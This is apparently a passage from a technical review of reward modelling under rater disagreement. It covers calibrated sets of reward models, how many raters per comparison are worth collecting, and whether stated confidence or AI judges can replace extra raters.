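In reinforcement learning it is an approximation. Let $\eta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, and let $\pi_0$ be that model's probability of writing a response. After ideal training, the probability that the new model writes the first response, given that it writes one of the two, is

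$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\eta}+\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{first})}{\pi_0(\text{second})}\right)$$

If the original model was equally likely to write either response and the first scores one point higher, this probability is 73% for $\eta=1$ and 99% for $\eta=0.2$. With a weak penalty, the trained model therefore almost always writes the higher-scoring response, unless the original model was much more likely to write the other. If it was a hundred times more likely to write the second response, the 99% falls to 60%.

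Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based on these probabilities would describe the trained language models more directly. They chose whole votes mainly because the alternative would make calibration depend on the original model, which complicates both the proofs and the training. The formula also shows that a single reward model can sometimes reproduce a split. With a score difference of $\ln 3$, $\eta=1$ and equal starting probabilities, one language model would write the two responses in a ratio of 75 to 25, but it couldn't give each user a consistent point of view.

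### How many reward models does it take?

A perfectly calibrated set always exists, since a developer could in principle give every person in the population her own reward model. For one prompt with $m$ responses, $m(m-1)/2+1$ models are enough, or 46 for ten responses. Halpern and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that finding these models is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every population share exactly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in $m$.

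Some tables of shares can't come from any mixture of rankings. Nobody can rank blunt above gentle, gentle above brief and brief above blunt, so those three shares can never add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. The restrictions multiply with more responses. The proof shows that a fast way to check them would also solve the known hard problem of ordering items to break as few "this before that" requirements as possible. Soft labels from small panels can violate the restrictions by accident. For example, if a different rater judges each of the three pairs, all three labels could be 1.

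The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem, because it concerns exact calibration in the worst case. Four responses have only 24 possible rankings, and with two responses per prompt, as in HelpSteer2, the shares can't conflict. The harder task there is predicting the shares for new prompts.

Theorem 2 gives up exactness and finds that a small set is enough. Draw $k$ people at random, take the reward function that matches each person's preferences, and weight them equally. The predicted share then behaves like a soft label from $k$ raters, so its expected squared error is

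$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}$$

If random draws achieve this on average, at least one set must do so as well. A developer who wants an error of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore needs no more than $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models, rounded up:

| Reward models | Guaranteed error $\varepsilon$ | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 18 |
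| 25 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 |

The number of models needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but halving the typical error takes four times as many models. For the eight models that Halpern and colleagues train, the guarantee is weak. A well-chosen set can do better than a random one, especially with unequal weights. For instance, the three models in the example can reproduce every share that four raters can produce. But the proof uses people's true reward functions, which nobody observes, so it doesn't show that a developer can learn such a set from votes.

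Theorem 4 addresses learning from a limited number of comparisons by bounding the gap between the error on the collected data and the error on new data, apart from the noise floor. The bound grows with the number of models, so a smaller set needs less data. For eight models that each consist of a linear layer on 4,096 features, the bound drops below 1, the largest possible error, only after about 40 million comparisons. PersonalLLM, the largest dataset in the experiments, has less than 1% as many. The bound guarantees nothing useful at that size, but bounds of this kind are usually very loose, so the theorem doesn't show that training will fail either.

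### Removing outliers

A set can match the overall split and still contain a reward model that almost everyone would object to. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score $\Phi$, the probability that the reward model and a randomly drawn rater choose differently on a random comparison. They call a model an outlier if

$$\Phi>\beta\,\Phi_{\min}+(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score any reward model could achieve and $\beta\ge2$ is a number the developer chooses. According to Theorem 3, outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight in an $\varepsilon$-calibrated set. The developer can remove them all, and the error of the remaining set is then at most $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$.

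With realistic numbers, the theorem guarantees very little. On HelpSteer2 the reported mean majority share is 74%, so even a model that always sides with the majority disagrees with raters 26% of the time. For $\beta=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the threshold is

$$3\times0.26+4\times0.05=0.98$$

No reward model can reach it. The most extreme one possible is the exact reverse of the best, and it would disagree with raters 74% of the time. Two further cases show what the theorem needs to become useful, again with $\varepsilon=0.0025$:

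| Best model's disagreement | $\beta$ | Outlier threshold | Highest possible disagreement | Weight of outliers, at most | Error after removal, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (HelpSteer2) | 3 | 98% | 74% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 16% (TL;DR) | 3 | 68% | 84% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 3% (imaginary) | 11 | 93% | 97% | 10% | 0.02 |

An error of 0.30 is worse than that of a model that always predicts 0.5, whose error is at most 0.25. The theorem allows removal with little error only when raters agree almost all the time, and in that case a developer has little reason to train a set of models.

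The proof shows that removing models with a combined weight of $w$ and rescaling the others changes each predicted share by at most $w$, which is more useful than the theorem itself. A developer who dislikes a model with 5% of the weight can therefore drop it without changing any predicted share by more than five percentage points. The procedure also needs no new votes, because it ranks the models by how much they differ from the set's own predictions.

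It is less clear whether a developer should remove outliers at all. In the lecture slides *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha states the aim as a set in which no ranking has a much worse Kemeny score than the best one. This score counts how often voters disagree with a ranking, but doesn't measure whether the ranking is harmful. Suppose a quarter of the population consistently wants the opposite of what everyone else wants. The reward model that represents them disagrees with a random rater 75% of the time, as much as any model could, so a developer using this score would remove it first, even though the set is meant to represent people like them.

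### Training one model after another

Optimising all the models and weights together would be too expensive, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, a technique known as forward stagewise additive modelling:

1. Train the first reward model on the soft labels with squared error.
2. For every comparison, compute the remaining error $e=s-q$, where $q$ comes from the votes of the models trained so far.
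3. Train the next reward model so that $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ comes as close as possible to $e$.
4. Recompute the weights of all the models to minimise the squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat from step 2, and stop at a fixed number of models or when the error on validation data no longer improves.

In the earlier 3–1 vote, with the blunt response listed first, the first model learns a predicted share of about 0.75. Its vote still counts as a whole vote, so $q=1$ and $e=-0.25$. The logistic function can't go below 0, so training pushes the second model firmly towards the gentle response. If every vote were 3–1 and the two models always disagreed like this, step 4 would give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

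One problem with the formula is that its result depends on which response comes first. With the gentle response listed first, the soft label is 0.25, the first model's vote gives $q=0$, and $e=+0.25$. The second model now settles at a probability of 0.25 for the gentle response, so it votes for the blunt one, as the first model did, and the error stays at +0.25.

A developer can avoid this by entering each comparison in both orders. The sum of the two squared errors is then smallest when $\sigma(r_1-r_2)=e+0.5$. In the example, that is 0.25 for the blunt response, so the second model scores the gentle one higher whichever comes first. Where the set is already right, the target is 0.5 and the new model isn't trained to favour either response.

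### Eight models against one

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of the four datasets that met their requirements, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B. They measured the squared difference between predicted and observed vote shares on prompts held back from training, and compared it with the lowest error that any single deterministic model could achieve. Such a model gives the whole vote to one response, and the best one always picks the majority's choice. Two to four reward models were enough to beat it on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six.

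The comparison fits the way developers use a reward model in best-of-n sampling, where it does give the whole vote to one response. As a test of how well the set predicts shares, though, it is very easy to pass. Let $m$ be the majority share of a comparison. The best deterministic model has a squared error of $(1-m)^2$, and a model that predicts 0.5 for everything has an error of $(m-0.5)^2$. The difference is

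$$(1-m)^2-(m-0.5)^2=0.75-m$$

So wherever the mean majority share is below 75%, a constant prediction of 0.5 beats the best deterministic model. Applied to the averages that Halpern and colleagues report, this gives:

| Dataset | Mean majority share | Advantage of always predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | −0.01 |
| TL;DR | 84% | −0.09 |

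Two reward models can produce this constant prediction without having learned anything, if one is the reverse of the other and both have a weight of 0.5. Beating the baseline on MultiPref or HelpSteer2 is therefore no evidence that the set recognises which comparisons divide people. (MultiPref's 63% is probably a counting error, but the constant would still win at the 69% expected from coin tosses.)

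On TL;DR the baseline is hard to beat, perhaps suspiciously so. To beat it, a set of reward models that is equally confident in all its predictions, and no more accurate where raters agree than where they disagree, would have to pick the observed winner in about 94% of comparisons. The raters sided with the majority only 84% of the time. A set that can identify contested comparisons could beat the baseline with lower accuracy, but this result needs an independent check more than any other.

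The comparison leaves out a single reward model that outputs probabilities. Halpern and colleagues had already trained one for each dataset, because the first model in every set learns from soft labels through the logistic function. They could have compared its predicted shares directly, but as a member of the set it casts only whole votes. Other researchers train single models to predict the share of votes for each response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes an AI judge trained this way, although the votes it learned from came from another AI model instead of people.

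Measuring errors against a few raters' votes distorts the comparison in the other direction. If the population is evenly divided and four people vote, a set that correctly predicts 0.5 has a measured error of 0.0625, all of it noise. The deterministic baseline's winner is chosen after the votes are in, so it benefits from chance majorities, and its measured error is 0.125. Against the true share, the baseline's error would be 0.25 and the set's would be zero. Using the votes therefore shrinks the set's advantage from 0.25 to 0.0625. Comparing the set with its own first member would avoid this problem, because both predictions are made before the votes are known.

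Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the reward models in a set differ from one another. Each model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They conclude that the models capture distinct preferences. The models trained on TL;DR, the smallest dataset, were the most alike.

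Low correlations are not enough to support that conclusion, because badly trained models would also rank responses differently. If models with a share $q$ of the total weight rank one response higher, two models drawn at random by weight have an expected tau of $(2q-1)^2$, the same formula as for kappa between two raters. The average tau of a calibrated set over such draws should therefore be close to the kappa of the people it represents. A lower value would mean that the models are more divided than the raters.

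The examples in the paper show modest differences. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models chose five cautious answers that varied in length and emphasis. For a prompt about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models chose the same answer, while the third chose one that included chess. Halpern and colleagues selected these prompts to illustrate their point. All the candidate answers to a prompt came from one language model, which limited how far the choices could diverge.

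### Different populations with the same shares

Even a perfectly calibrated set doesn't reveal what groups of people are behind the votes. Consider two populations that rank the three responses to the business-plan prompt:

| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First population | blunt, gentle, brief | brief, gentle, blunt |
| Second population | gentle, blunt, brief | brief, blunt, gentle |

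In both populations, every pair of responses splits people 50/50. But nobody in the first population ranks the gentle response first, and nobody in the second ranks the blunt one first. A set of reward models calibrated on pairs could match either population. Halpern and colleagues note that votes on pairs can't determine how many people would rank a response first among several, and that a project would have to collect rankings or ask raters to pick the best of three or more responses.

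The same problem arises between prompts. Suppose people split evenly between a short and a long response on two prompts. Perhaps the same half likes short responses both times, or a person's choice on one prompt has nothing to do with her choice on the other. The shares are the same in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart if the dataset doesn't record who cast which vote, however many raters judge each comparison. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any set of reward models that matches the shares and don't claim to recover the real groups. Their reward models shouldn't be labelled as the views of "experts" or "older users", for example.

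This is harmless if the system draws a model at random for each request, but it matters if the system picks one to suit a particular user. If she prefers a short answer to the first prompt, the set may contain a model that scores short answers higher on every prompt, or one that does so only on that prompt. The developer cannot tell from the votes which of these resembles a real person.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find that a single language model serving several types of user should maximise the average reward across those types, and that learning to do so requires some information about the raters. Even minimal information brings a clear improvement. With feedback from every user type, a developer can learn the best model, but no loss function that trains it directly on the votes is both reliable and efficient with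 data.

Another option is to ask the new user. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) start from anonymous votes on pairs of behaviours in simulated driving and robot tasks. They represent each behaviour as a list of numbers, subtract the rejected one from the preferred one, and find the few directions in which these differences vary most. A new user then judges some pairs, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict her answers. In driving, users may differ in how much they value speed, keeping to the right lane and avoiding collisions.

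Kalra and colleagues report better predictions for new users than an earlier method that required voters' identities. Their method isn't designed to reproduce a split, because its weights describe one person, whereas those of Halpern and colleagues describe a population. It also assumes that everyone's preferences combine the same few directions, which is more plausible for a driving task with three goals than for open-ended conversation.

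## How many raters are enough, and when are more responses worth more?

Two raters per comparison are the minimum for measuring disagreement, but they give only a rough estimate of how opinion splits. Adding raters makes each soft label more precise, but a fixed budget then covers fewer comparisons, so the best number depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### How precise is one soft label?

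Suppose 70% of people would prefer the first of two responses. Two randomly chosen raters would then agree 58% of the time, both choosing the first response in 49% of cases and the second in 9%. With $n$ raters, the standard error of a soft label is $\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)/n}$, where $p^*$ is the share of all people who prefer the first response.

| Raters | Standard error | Unanimous | Evenly split | Less popular response wins |
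|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 58% | 42% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% | Impossible | 22% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 25% | 26% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 0.09 | Almost never | Impossible | 2% |

Halving the error takes four times as many raters. For a 95% margin of ±10 percentage points, a developer would need about 80 people to rate this one comparison. The datasets described earlier average at most ten raters per comparison, so each soft label is a poor estimate of how opinion is divided.

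### Pulling extreme labels towards the average

A 2–0 vote produces a soft label of 1, but a third rater might well disagree. A developer can allow for this by adding the same number of imaginary votes, $a$, to each side:

$$\tilde s=\frac{k+a}{n+2a}$$

Here $k$ is the number of real votes for the first response. In statistical terms, the developer assumes that the population shares follow a beta distribution. Both responses get the same number of imaginary votes because the average share is 0.5 when their order is random.

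The right value of $a$ depends on the dataset's average disagreement rate $D$, and for this distribution it is $D/(1-2D)$. If raters never disagree, $a$ is zero and the labels stay as they are. If they disagree half the time, $a$ is infinite and every label becomes 0.5. The labellers of Reddit summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, so $D=0.28$ and $a=0.28/0.44\approx0.64$. A 2–0 vote then becomes

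$$\tilde s=\frac{2+0.64}{2+1.27}\approx0.81$$

With two raters, this adjustment reduces the average squared error of the labels from 0.07 to 0.043, about as much as 1.27 extra raters per comparison would. With ten raters, the error falls only from 0.014 to 0.012.

Smoothed labels are useful for judging individual comparisons, but they can distort training. If 90% of people prefer the first response in many similar comparisons, the raw labels from two raters average 0.9, while the smoothed ones average 0.74. A reward model that treats these comparisons alike would learn the correct 90% share from the raw labels but only 74% from the smoothed ones.

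### What can a whole dataset reveal?

Pairs of raters can agree 72% of the time in very different datasets. In a uniform dataset, about 83% of people prefer the more popular response in every comparison. In a mixed dataset, people are evenly divided on 56% of the comparisons and unanimous on the other 44%. A developer with two votes per comparison can't tell these datasets apart, because the agreement rate is the same in both.

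A third rater doesn't help if the order of the responses is arbitrary. Three raters are unanimous with probability

$$p^{*3}+(1-p^*)^3=1-3p^*(1-p^*)$$

The only unknown in this formula is $p^*(1-p^*)$, which also determines how often two raters disagree. Its average is 0.14 in both datasets, so three raters are unanimous 58% of the time in both. Four raters split 2–2 with probability $6p^{*2}(1-p^*)^2$, which depends on the square of that product, and its average differs between the datasets:

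| Split among four raters | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0, either way | 48% | 51% |
| 3–1, either way | 40% | 28% |
| 2–2 | 12% | 21% |

About 200 comparisons with four votes each are enough to tell the two apart roughly 95% of the time.

Real datasets probably lie somewhere between these extremes. *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing* (2010) describes crowdsourced data in which people strongly agreed on many items and completely disagreed on others, which is closer to the mixed dataset. The uniform dataset resembles the simulated data common in research on repeated labels, where every label has the same chance of being wrong.

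The general theory comes from Tian and colleagues, whose coin-tossing result appeared earlier. They estimate the average of $p^k$ from the share of each coin's groups of $k$ tosses that are all heads, then search for a distribution of biases that matches these averages. They measure the error as the average distance probability would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With enough coins and $t$ tosses of each, the error is at most of order $1/t$, compared with order $1/\sqrt t$ if each coin's observed share of heads is treated as its true bias.

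They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below $1/(4t)$, even with unlimited coins. This limit is 0.125 for two votes per comparison and 0.0625 for four. The uniform and mixed datasets are 0.26 apart on this measure. With four votes, the guarantee for their method is too loose to be useful, since its main term is $\pi/4$, or 0.79, and the largest possible error is 1.

Tian and colleagues suggest using the recovered distribution to correct individual estimates, as the beta distribution did above. With four raters, the correction depends heavily on which distribution is right:

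| Vote | Raw soft label | Beta distribution | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4–0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

In the mixed dataset, a 3–1 vote can come only from an evenly divided population, because everyone agrees on the other comparisons. In the uniform dataset, the same vote almost always means that 83% of people prefer the winner. After two votes, the correction is the same for every distribution with 72% agreement.

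### More votes or more comparisons?

Suppose a developer has 1,200 votes to spend and wants to know how often people prefer the shorter response. With $N$ comparisons and $n$ raters on each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p^*)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}{n}\right)$$

Extra raters reduce only the second term, while extra comparisons reduce both. If raters agree 72% of the time and prefer the shorter response half the time overall, the first term is 0.11 and the second is $0.14/n$:

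| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 600 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 300 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 120 | 3.2 points |

Spreading the votes over many comparisons gives the best result for any average in which each soft label enters linearly. Two examples are the difference between two models' squared errors and the slope of the training loss, $\sigma(\Delta)-s$. Because this slope is linear in the soft label $s$, many comparisons are also better for training a single reward model.

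When the aim is to find the better of two models, one label per item is still best if the majority vote replaces the soft label. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study classifiers that choose between two answers, where the right answer is the one most raters would give. They prove that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier. A search over almost five billion combinations of settings found no exception for smaller budgets.

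For example, if each label is right with probability $q$, taking the majority of three labels multiplies the expected difference between the classifiers' measured accuracies by $1+2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1.5. But with the same total number of labels, the test covers only a third as many items, which multiplies the sampling error by about $\sqrt3$, or 1.73. The sampling error therefore grows by more than the difference does.

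One label per item can be enough to compare a fairly large number of classifiers. In one of Dorner and Hardt's examples, the labels are right 75% of the time, the best classifier is right 85% of the time, and the others are right 75% of the time. In that case, 1,500 labels are enough to guarantee a 95% chance of picking the best of more than 17 classifiers.

They make exceptions when a developer wants a model's exact accuracy, when new items are expensive, or when labelling errors favour the worse classifier, which can happen if that classifier trained on part of the test set. They also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample to find unclear instructions before labelling at scale.

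The cost of new items matters for preference data, because somebody has to find a prompt and generate two responses. If a new comparison costs as much as $c$ votes, the variance formula gives the best number of raters as approximately

$$n=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p^*)}}$$

With the values above, two raters are best when $c$ is about 3, and four when it is about 13. Generating responses with a language model is usually cheap, so a high $c$ is more plausible for prompts that experts write by hand.

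### Why some studies recommend dozens of raters

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reach almost the opposite conclusion. They fitted statistical distributions to ratings from real datasets, including one of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. From these distributions they simulated a pool of raters and two models. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the raters' answers, and the other's were slightly distorted. They then checked how many ratings they needed to show that the undistorted model was better.

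When performance was measured by mean absolute error, the distance between the average model answer and the average human rating, even 1,000 items required at least 25 raters each. For a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 raters per item could be better than fewer. But when the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, more items with fewer raters each worked better.

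The choice of measure explains part of the difference. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response, and one reward model correctly predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.8. Their expected absolute errors against the soft label are:

| Raters | Prediction of 0.7 | Prediction of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

With one rater, the overconfident model appears better, and with two, the models are nearly tied. Squared error favours the correct model by 0.01 on average, however many raters there are. A developer who uses squared error therefore has much less need for large panels.

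The simulation also differs from a test of reward models. Homan and colleagues drew as many answers from each model as from the raters, so a larger panel also made the models' average answers more precise. A reward model normally gives the same score every time, so averaging more of its scores doesn't add precision.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fitted distributions with repeated random draws from real ratings. One of its datasets was a part of DICES in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so the overlap in DICES is in safety ratings, not in choices between two responses.

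The researchers again compared an undistorted model with a distorted one, in which they had randomly changed 30% of the answers. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a statistically significant difference, with the number of raters per item that worked best at that total:

| Dataset | Accuracy against the most common rating | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| DICES | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
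| D3code, offensive language | 10,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, each rating drawn separately | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |
| Toxicity, each rater's ratings kept together | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

At 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. Ten can be enough in the study because the researchers distorted the second model's answers at random, which makes it slightly worse on every item. Real reward models may differ on factual questions but hardly at all on creative writing. A test on ten items could easily miss such a difference, so the study probably overstates how many ratings a developer should collect for each item when the total is fixed.

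Its result on repeated raters is more useful. On the toxicity data, the required total was two to five times as large, depending on the measure, when the simulation kept together each person's ratings of a batch of 20 comments. A harsh rater is harsh on the whole batch, so those 20 ratings are not independent evidence about the population. Similarly, a developer who has the same four people judge 10,000 comparisons has measured only four people's opinions.

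### How much does each extra vote add?

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how much each person's label helps predict another person's. It used three dialogue datasets in which three people had labelled the emotion in each line. Wen, Zhang and Tan hid one person's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the other two.

| Collection | Increase in the probability of the hidden label from the first vote | Further increase from the second vote |
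|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 79% | 25% |
| M3ED | 78% | 20% |
| EmoWOZ | 20% | 7% |

These figures are geometric averages, calculated from the drop in the models' log loss. A second vote is clearly informative, but less so than the first. A choice between two responses contains less information than a choice among six or seven emotions. For comparisons with 72% agreement, the first vote would raise the predicted probability of another rater's choice by about 11%, and the second would raise it by about a further 5%.

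Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of allocating the same number of votes, either evenly across all lines or three each on some lines and none on the rest. Even allocation worked better in all 15 combinations of dataset and vote budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

This supports spreading the budget, but only indirectly. The test was about predicting how people would label the next line of dialogue, and the prediction errors for the next line were only weakly correlated with those for the same line. The concentrated plan also left some lines with no votes, so the test doesn't show whether one vote on every comparison is better than two votes on half of them.

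For training, the evidence is mixed. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, derives a threshold of rater quality above which labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times. His algorithm can estimate each rater's quality from single labels by checking how often the rater disagrees with the model. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to a set of handwritten digits and found that repeated labels became more important as the errors increased. Dorner and Hardt's literature review lists one study where many labels per example helped decision trees learn from very noisy data, and another where single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise.

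These studies treat disagreement as error, which implies that a comparison that splits people 60/40 needs more votes to establish the right answer. That argument for repeated labels doesn't transfer directly to soft labels, where the target is the share of people who prefer each response. It still applies if the splits come from careless raters.

### Choosing which comparisons to rate again

A developer can collect more votes on some comparisons than on others. In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people should label next. *Re-Active Learning* (2016) extends this to examples that already have a label, because another label on one of them may be more useful than a label on a new example. *ActiveLab* (2023) scores labelled and unlabelled examples together in each round, so the next vote can go to either.

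These methods were designed to find one correct label. Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied which examples several people should label when disagreement is legitimate. According to *ACTOR* (2023), their approach improved on passive learning, in which examples are chosen without input from the model. *ACTOR* builds on their work by giving the model a separate output for each rater.

Active learning commonly selects the examples about which the model is least certain, but this rule can waste votes when disagreement is legitimate. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 0.5 for a comparison that divides people evenly. The rule would keep sending raters to it, although their votes would only confirm the prediction. Another comparison with a prediction of 0.9 and a true share of 0.5 would get no votes, even though votes on it would improve the model much more. *The Interaction Between Supervised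 Learning and Crowdsourcing* likewise distinguishes the raters' uncertainty from the classifier's when it discusses how to spend a labelling budget.

Wen and colleagues tested several rules for allocating votes. A trained model that estimated how much each line would benefit from more votes did better than spreading votes evenly at all five budgets on two datasets. It did worse on the third because nothing in its inputs predicted which lines needed more votes. Simple rules based on uncertainty also gave inconsistent results. Wen and colleagues recommend using existing data to check whether the benefit of more votes is predictable before building such a system.

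Another approach is to keep collecting votes on each item until the result seems certain. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested this with ten simulated labellers and a budget of 15,000 labels. Its method needed an average of 2.75 labels per image, compared with 4.78 for the next most efficient method. With less reliable labellers, the gap narrowed to 4.07 labels per image compared with 5.

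Stopping rules bias soft labels. Suppose a developer collects two votes on each comparison and a third only if the first two differ. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the soft label averages 0.73 instead of 0.70, because the developer stops early when the first two votes agree. Measured disagreement is biased much more, with the share of vote pairs that differ averaging 0.28 instead of the true rate of 0.42. The developer can avoid this second bias by measuring disagreement from only the first two votes and using the third only to choose a winner.

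### How many raters for each purpose?

**Training.** One vote on each of many comparisons is the best starting point for a single Bradley–Terry model. A second vote on 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons, used to check the model's predicted vote shares, adds only 2% to the cost of 50,000 single votes. The sets of reward models in the previous section need at least two votes on every comparison. Three or four votes give finer labels, but there is little evidence that they justify halving the number of prompts unless new comparisons are expensive.

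Two raters per comparison are enough to measure average disagreement, although three or four give a slightly more precise estimate from the same number of votes because they form more pairs. With 2,000 votes in the mixed dataset, the 95% margin of error for the disagreement rate is ±2.8 percentage points with two raters per comparison, ±2.5 with three, ±2.6 with four and ±3.5 with ten. Four raters also show whether disagreement is concentrated in some comparisons, so four is the better choice for a sample meant to describe the whole dataset.

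**Flagging contested comparisons.** This takes the most raters, because each comparison has to supply its own evidence. Suppose some comparisons divide people evenly and the rest split them 90/10:

| Raters | Rule for flagging | Evenly divided comparisons flagged | 90/10 comparisons flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | They differ | 50% | 18% |
| 4 | 2–2 split | 38% | 5% |
| 4 | Anyone dissents | 88% | 34% |
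| 10 | At least three dissent | 89% | 7% |

With four raters per comparison, a developer either misses most contested comparisons or flags a third of the others. Collecting votes in two stages helps a little. The developer can start with two votes on each comparison and add eight more wherever those two differ. If a fifth of the comparisons are evenly divided, this takes an average of about four votes per comparison. Flagging comparisons where at least three of the ten raters dissent then catches 46% of the evenly divided ones and flags 3% of the others. The evenly divided comparisons that it misses are mostly those where the first two raters happened to agree.

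The most efficient way to compare two reward models is usually to collect one vote per pair of responses and score the models by squared error. If 70% of people prefer the first response in every pair, about 660 single votes give an 80% chance of showing that a model that predicts 0.7 is better than one that predicts 0.8. Collecting the same number of votes on fewer pairs would work equally well only if the difference between the models' errors were the same for every pair. Measuring how far the better model is from the true shares still requires a second vote on at least a random part of the test set.

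## Can stated confidence or AI judges take the place of a second rater?

Because every extra vote costs money, developers have looked for cheaper substitutes. They can ask one rater how sure she is, combine the outputs of several reward models by majority vote and record the vote share, or use a language model to predict how people would split. Each method produces a fraction that developers could use as a soft label, but the fractions measure different things.

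### What one rater's confidence measures

A rater's confidence measures her own doubt. If one rater is certain that the first of two poems is better and another is certain that the second is, a developer who asked only one of them would see no sign that they disagree.

At best, one rater's stated confidence shows how often she would switch if asked again. It leaves out the disagreement caused by stable differences between people, which nobody can estimate from one person.

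Stated probabilities can still make several raters' answers more informative. The earlier firm, wavering and mixed populations all had a population share of 0.75. If raters accurately report how likely they are to choose the first response, the savings depend on which population they come from:

| Population | Squared error of one vote | Squared error of one stated probability | Raters needed, compared with votes |
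|---|---|---|---|
| Firm: each rater always makes the same choice | 0.19 | 0.19 | The same number |
| Mixed: half are firm, half toss a coin | 0.19 | 0.06 | A third as many |
| Wavering: everyone has the same doubt | 0.19 | 0 | One |

Stated probabilities therefore help most when people share the same doubts, and not at all when they have firm and opposite preferences. The table also assumes that someone who is "75% sure" would choose the first response three times out of four, but someone who is only 51% sure may choose it every time.

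Labelling blurry images is closer to the wavering case. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label 1,000 small images from a standard collection. Participants named the most likely category and gave its probability, could add a second category, and marked those they considered impossible. With about six people per image, the soft labels were similar to those in CIFAR-10H, which come from about 51 ordinary votes per image. The entropies of the two sets had a correlation of 0.60. Image classifiers trained on the two sets performed about equally well, with cross-entropies of 1.37 and 1.33 on held-out CIFAR-10H labels, compared with 2.03 for classifiers trained on hard labels.

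These figures alone don't show how much the probabilities contributed, because six ordinary votes would also have captured part of the split. Each answer took considerably longer to give. Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers would respond, so the answers may partly be predictions of other people's votes.

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) added raters' stated confidence to soft labels for text classification. This raised the F1 score from 71.0 to 73.7 for tweets about vaccines and from 68.2 to 71.1 for articles debunking false claims about COVID-19. With hard labels, weighting votes by confidence also raised F1, from 70.2 to 73.1 for the tweets and from 67.1 to 69.0 for the articles. Part of the gain with soft labels therefore probably came from picking the right label more often.

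The researchers assumed that every text had one correct label, and they tested on texts with either one confident rater or several confident raters who agreed. Their results show that confidence can help a classifier find the right answer, but not that it predicts how people split between labels.

Wu and colleagues also needed more than one rater per text when they tried to make different people's confidence comparable. One person's "90% sure" may be another's "70% sure", so they adjusted each rater's confidence scores according to how often other raters of the same text agreed with her. On the tweets, this raised the F1 score from 74.5 to 75.2, after they had also added raters' second choices. On the articles, it lowered the F1 score from 71.1 to 70.4, which they attribute partly to the smaller overlap between raters.

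### How many raters are ten reward models worth?

Halpern and colleagues allow distinct reward models as raters, and PersonalLLM gets all its votes from ten of them. But distinct models aren't necessarily independent, because reward models often start from the same few language models and learn from overlapping preference datasets. If the people who labelled one dataset tended to prefer long answers, every model trained on it may learn to favour them.

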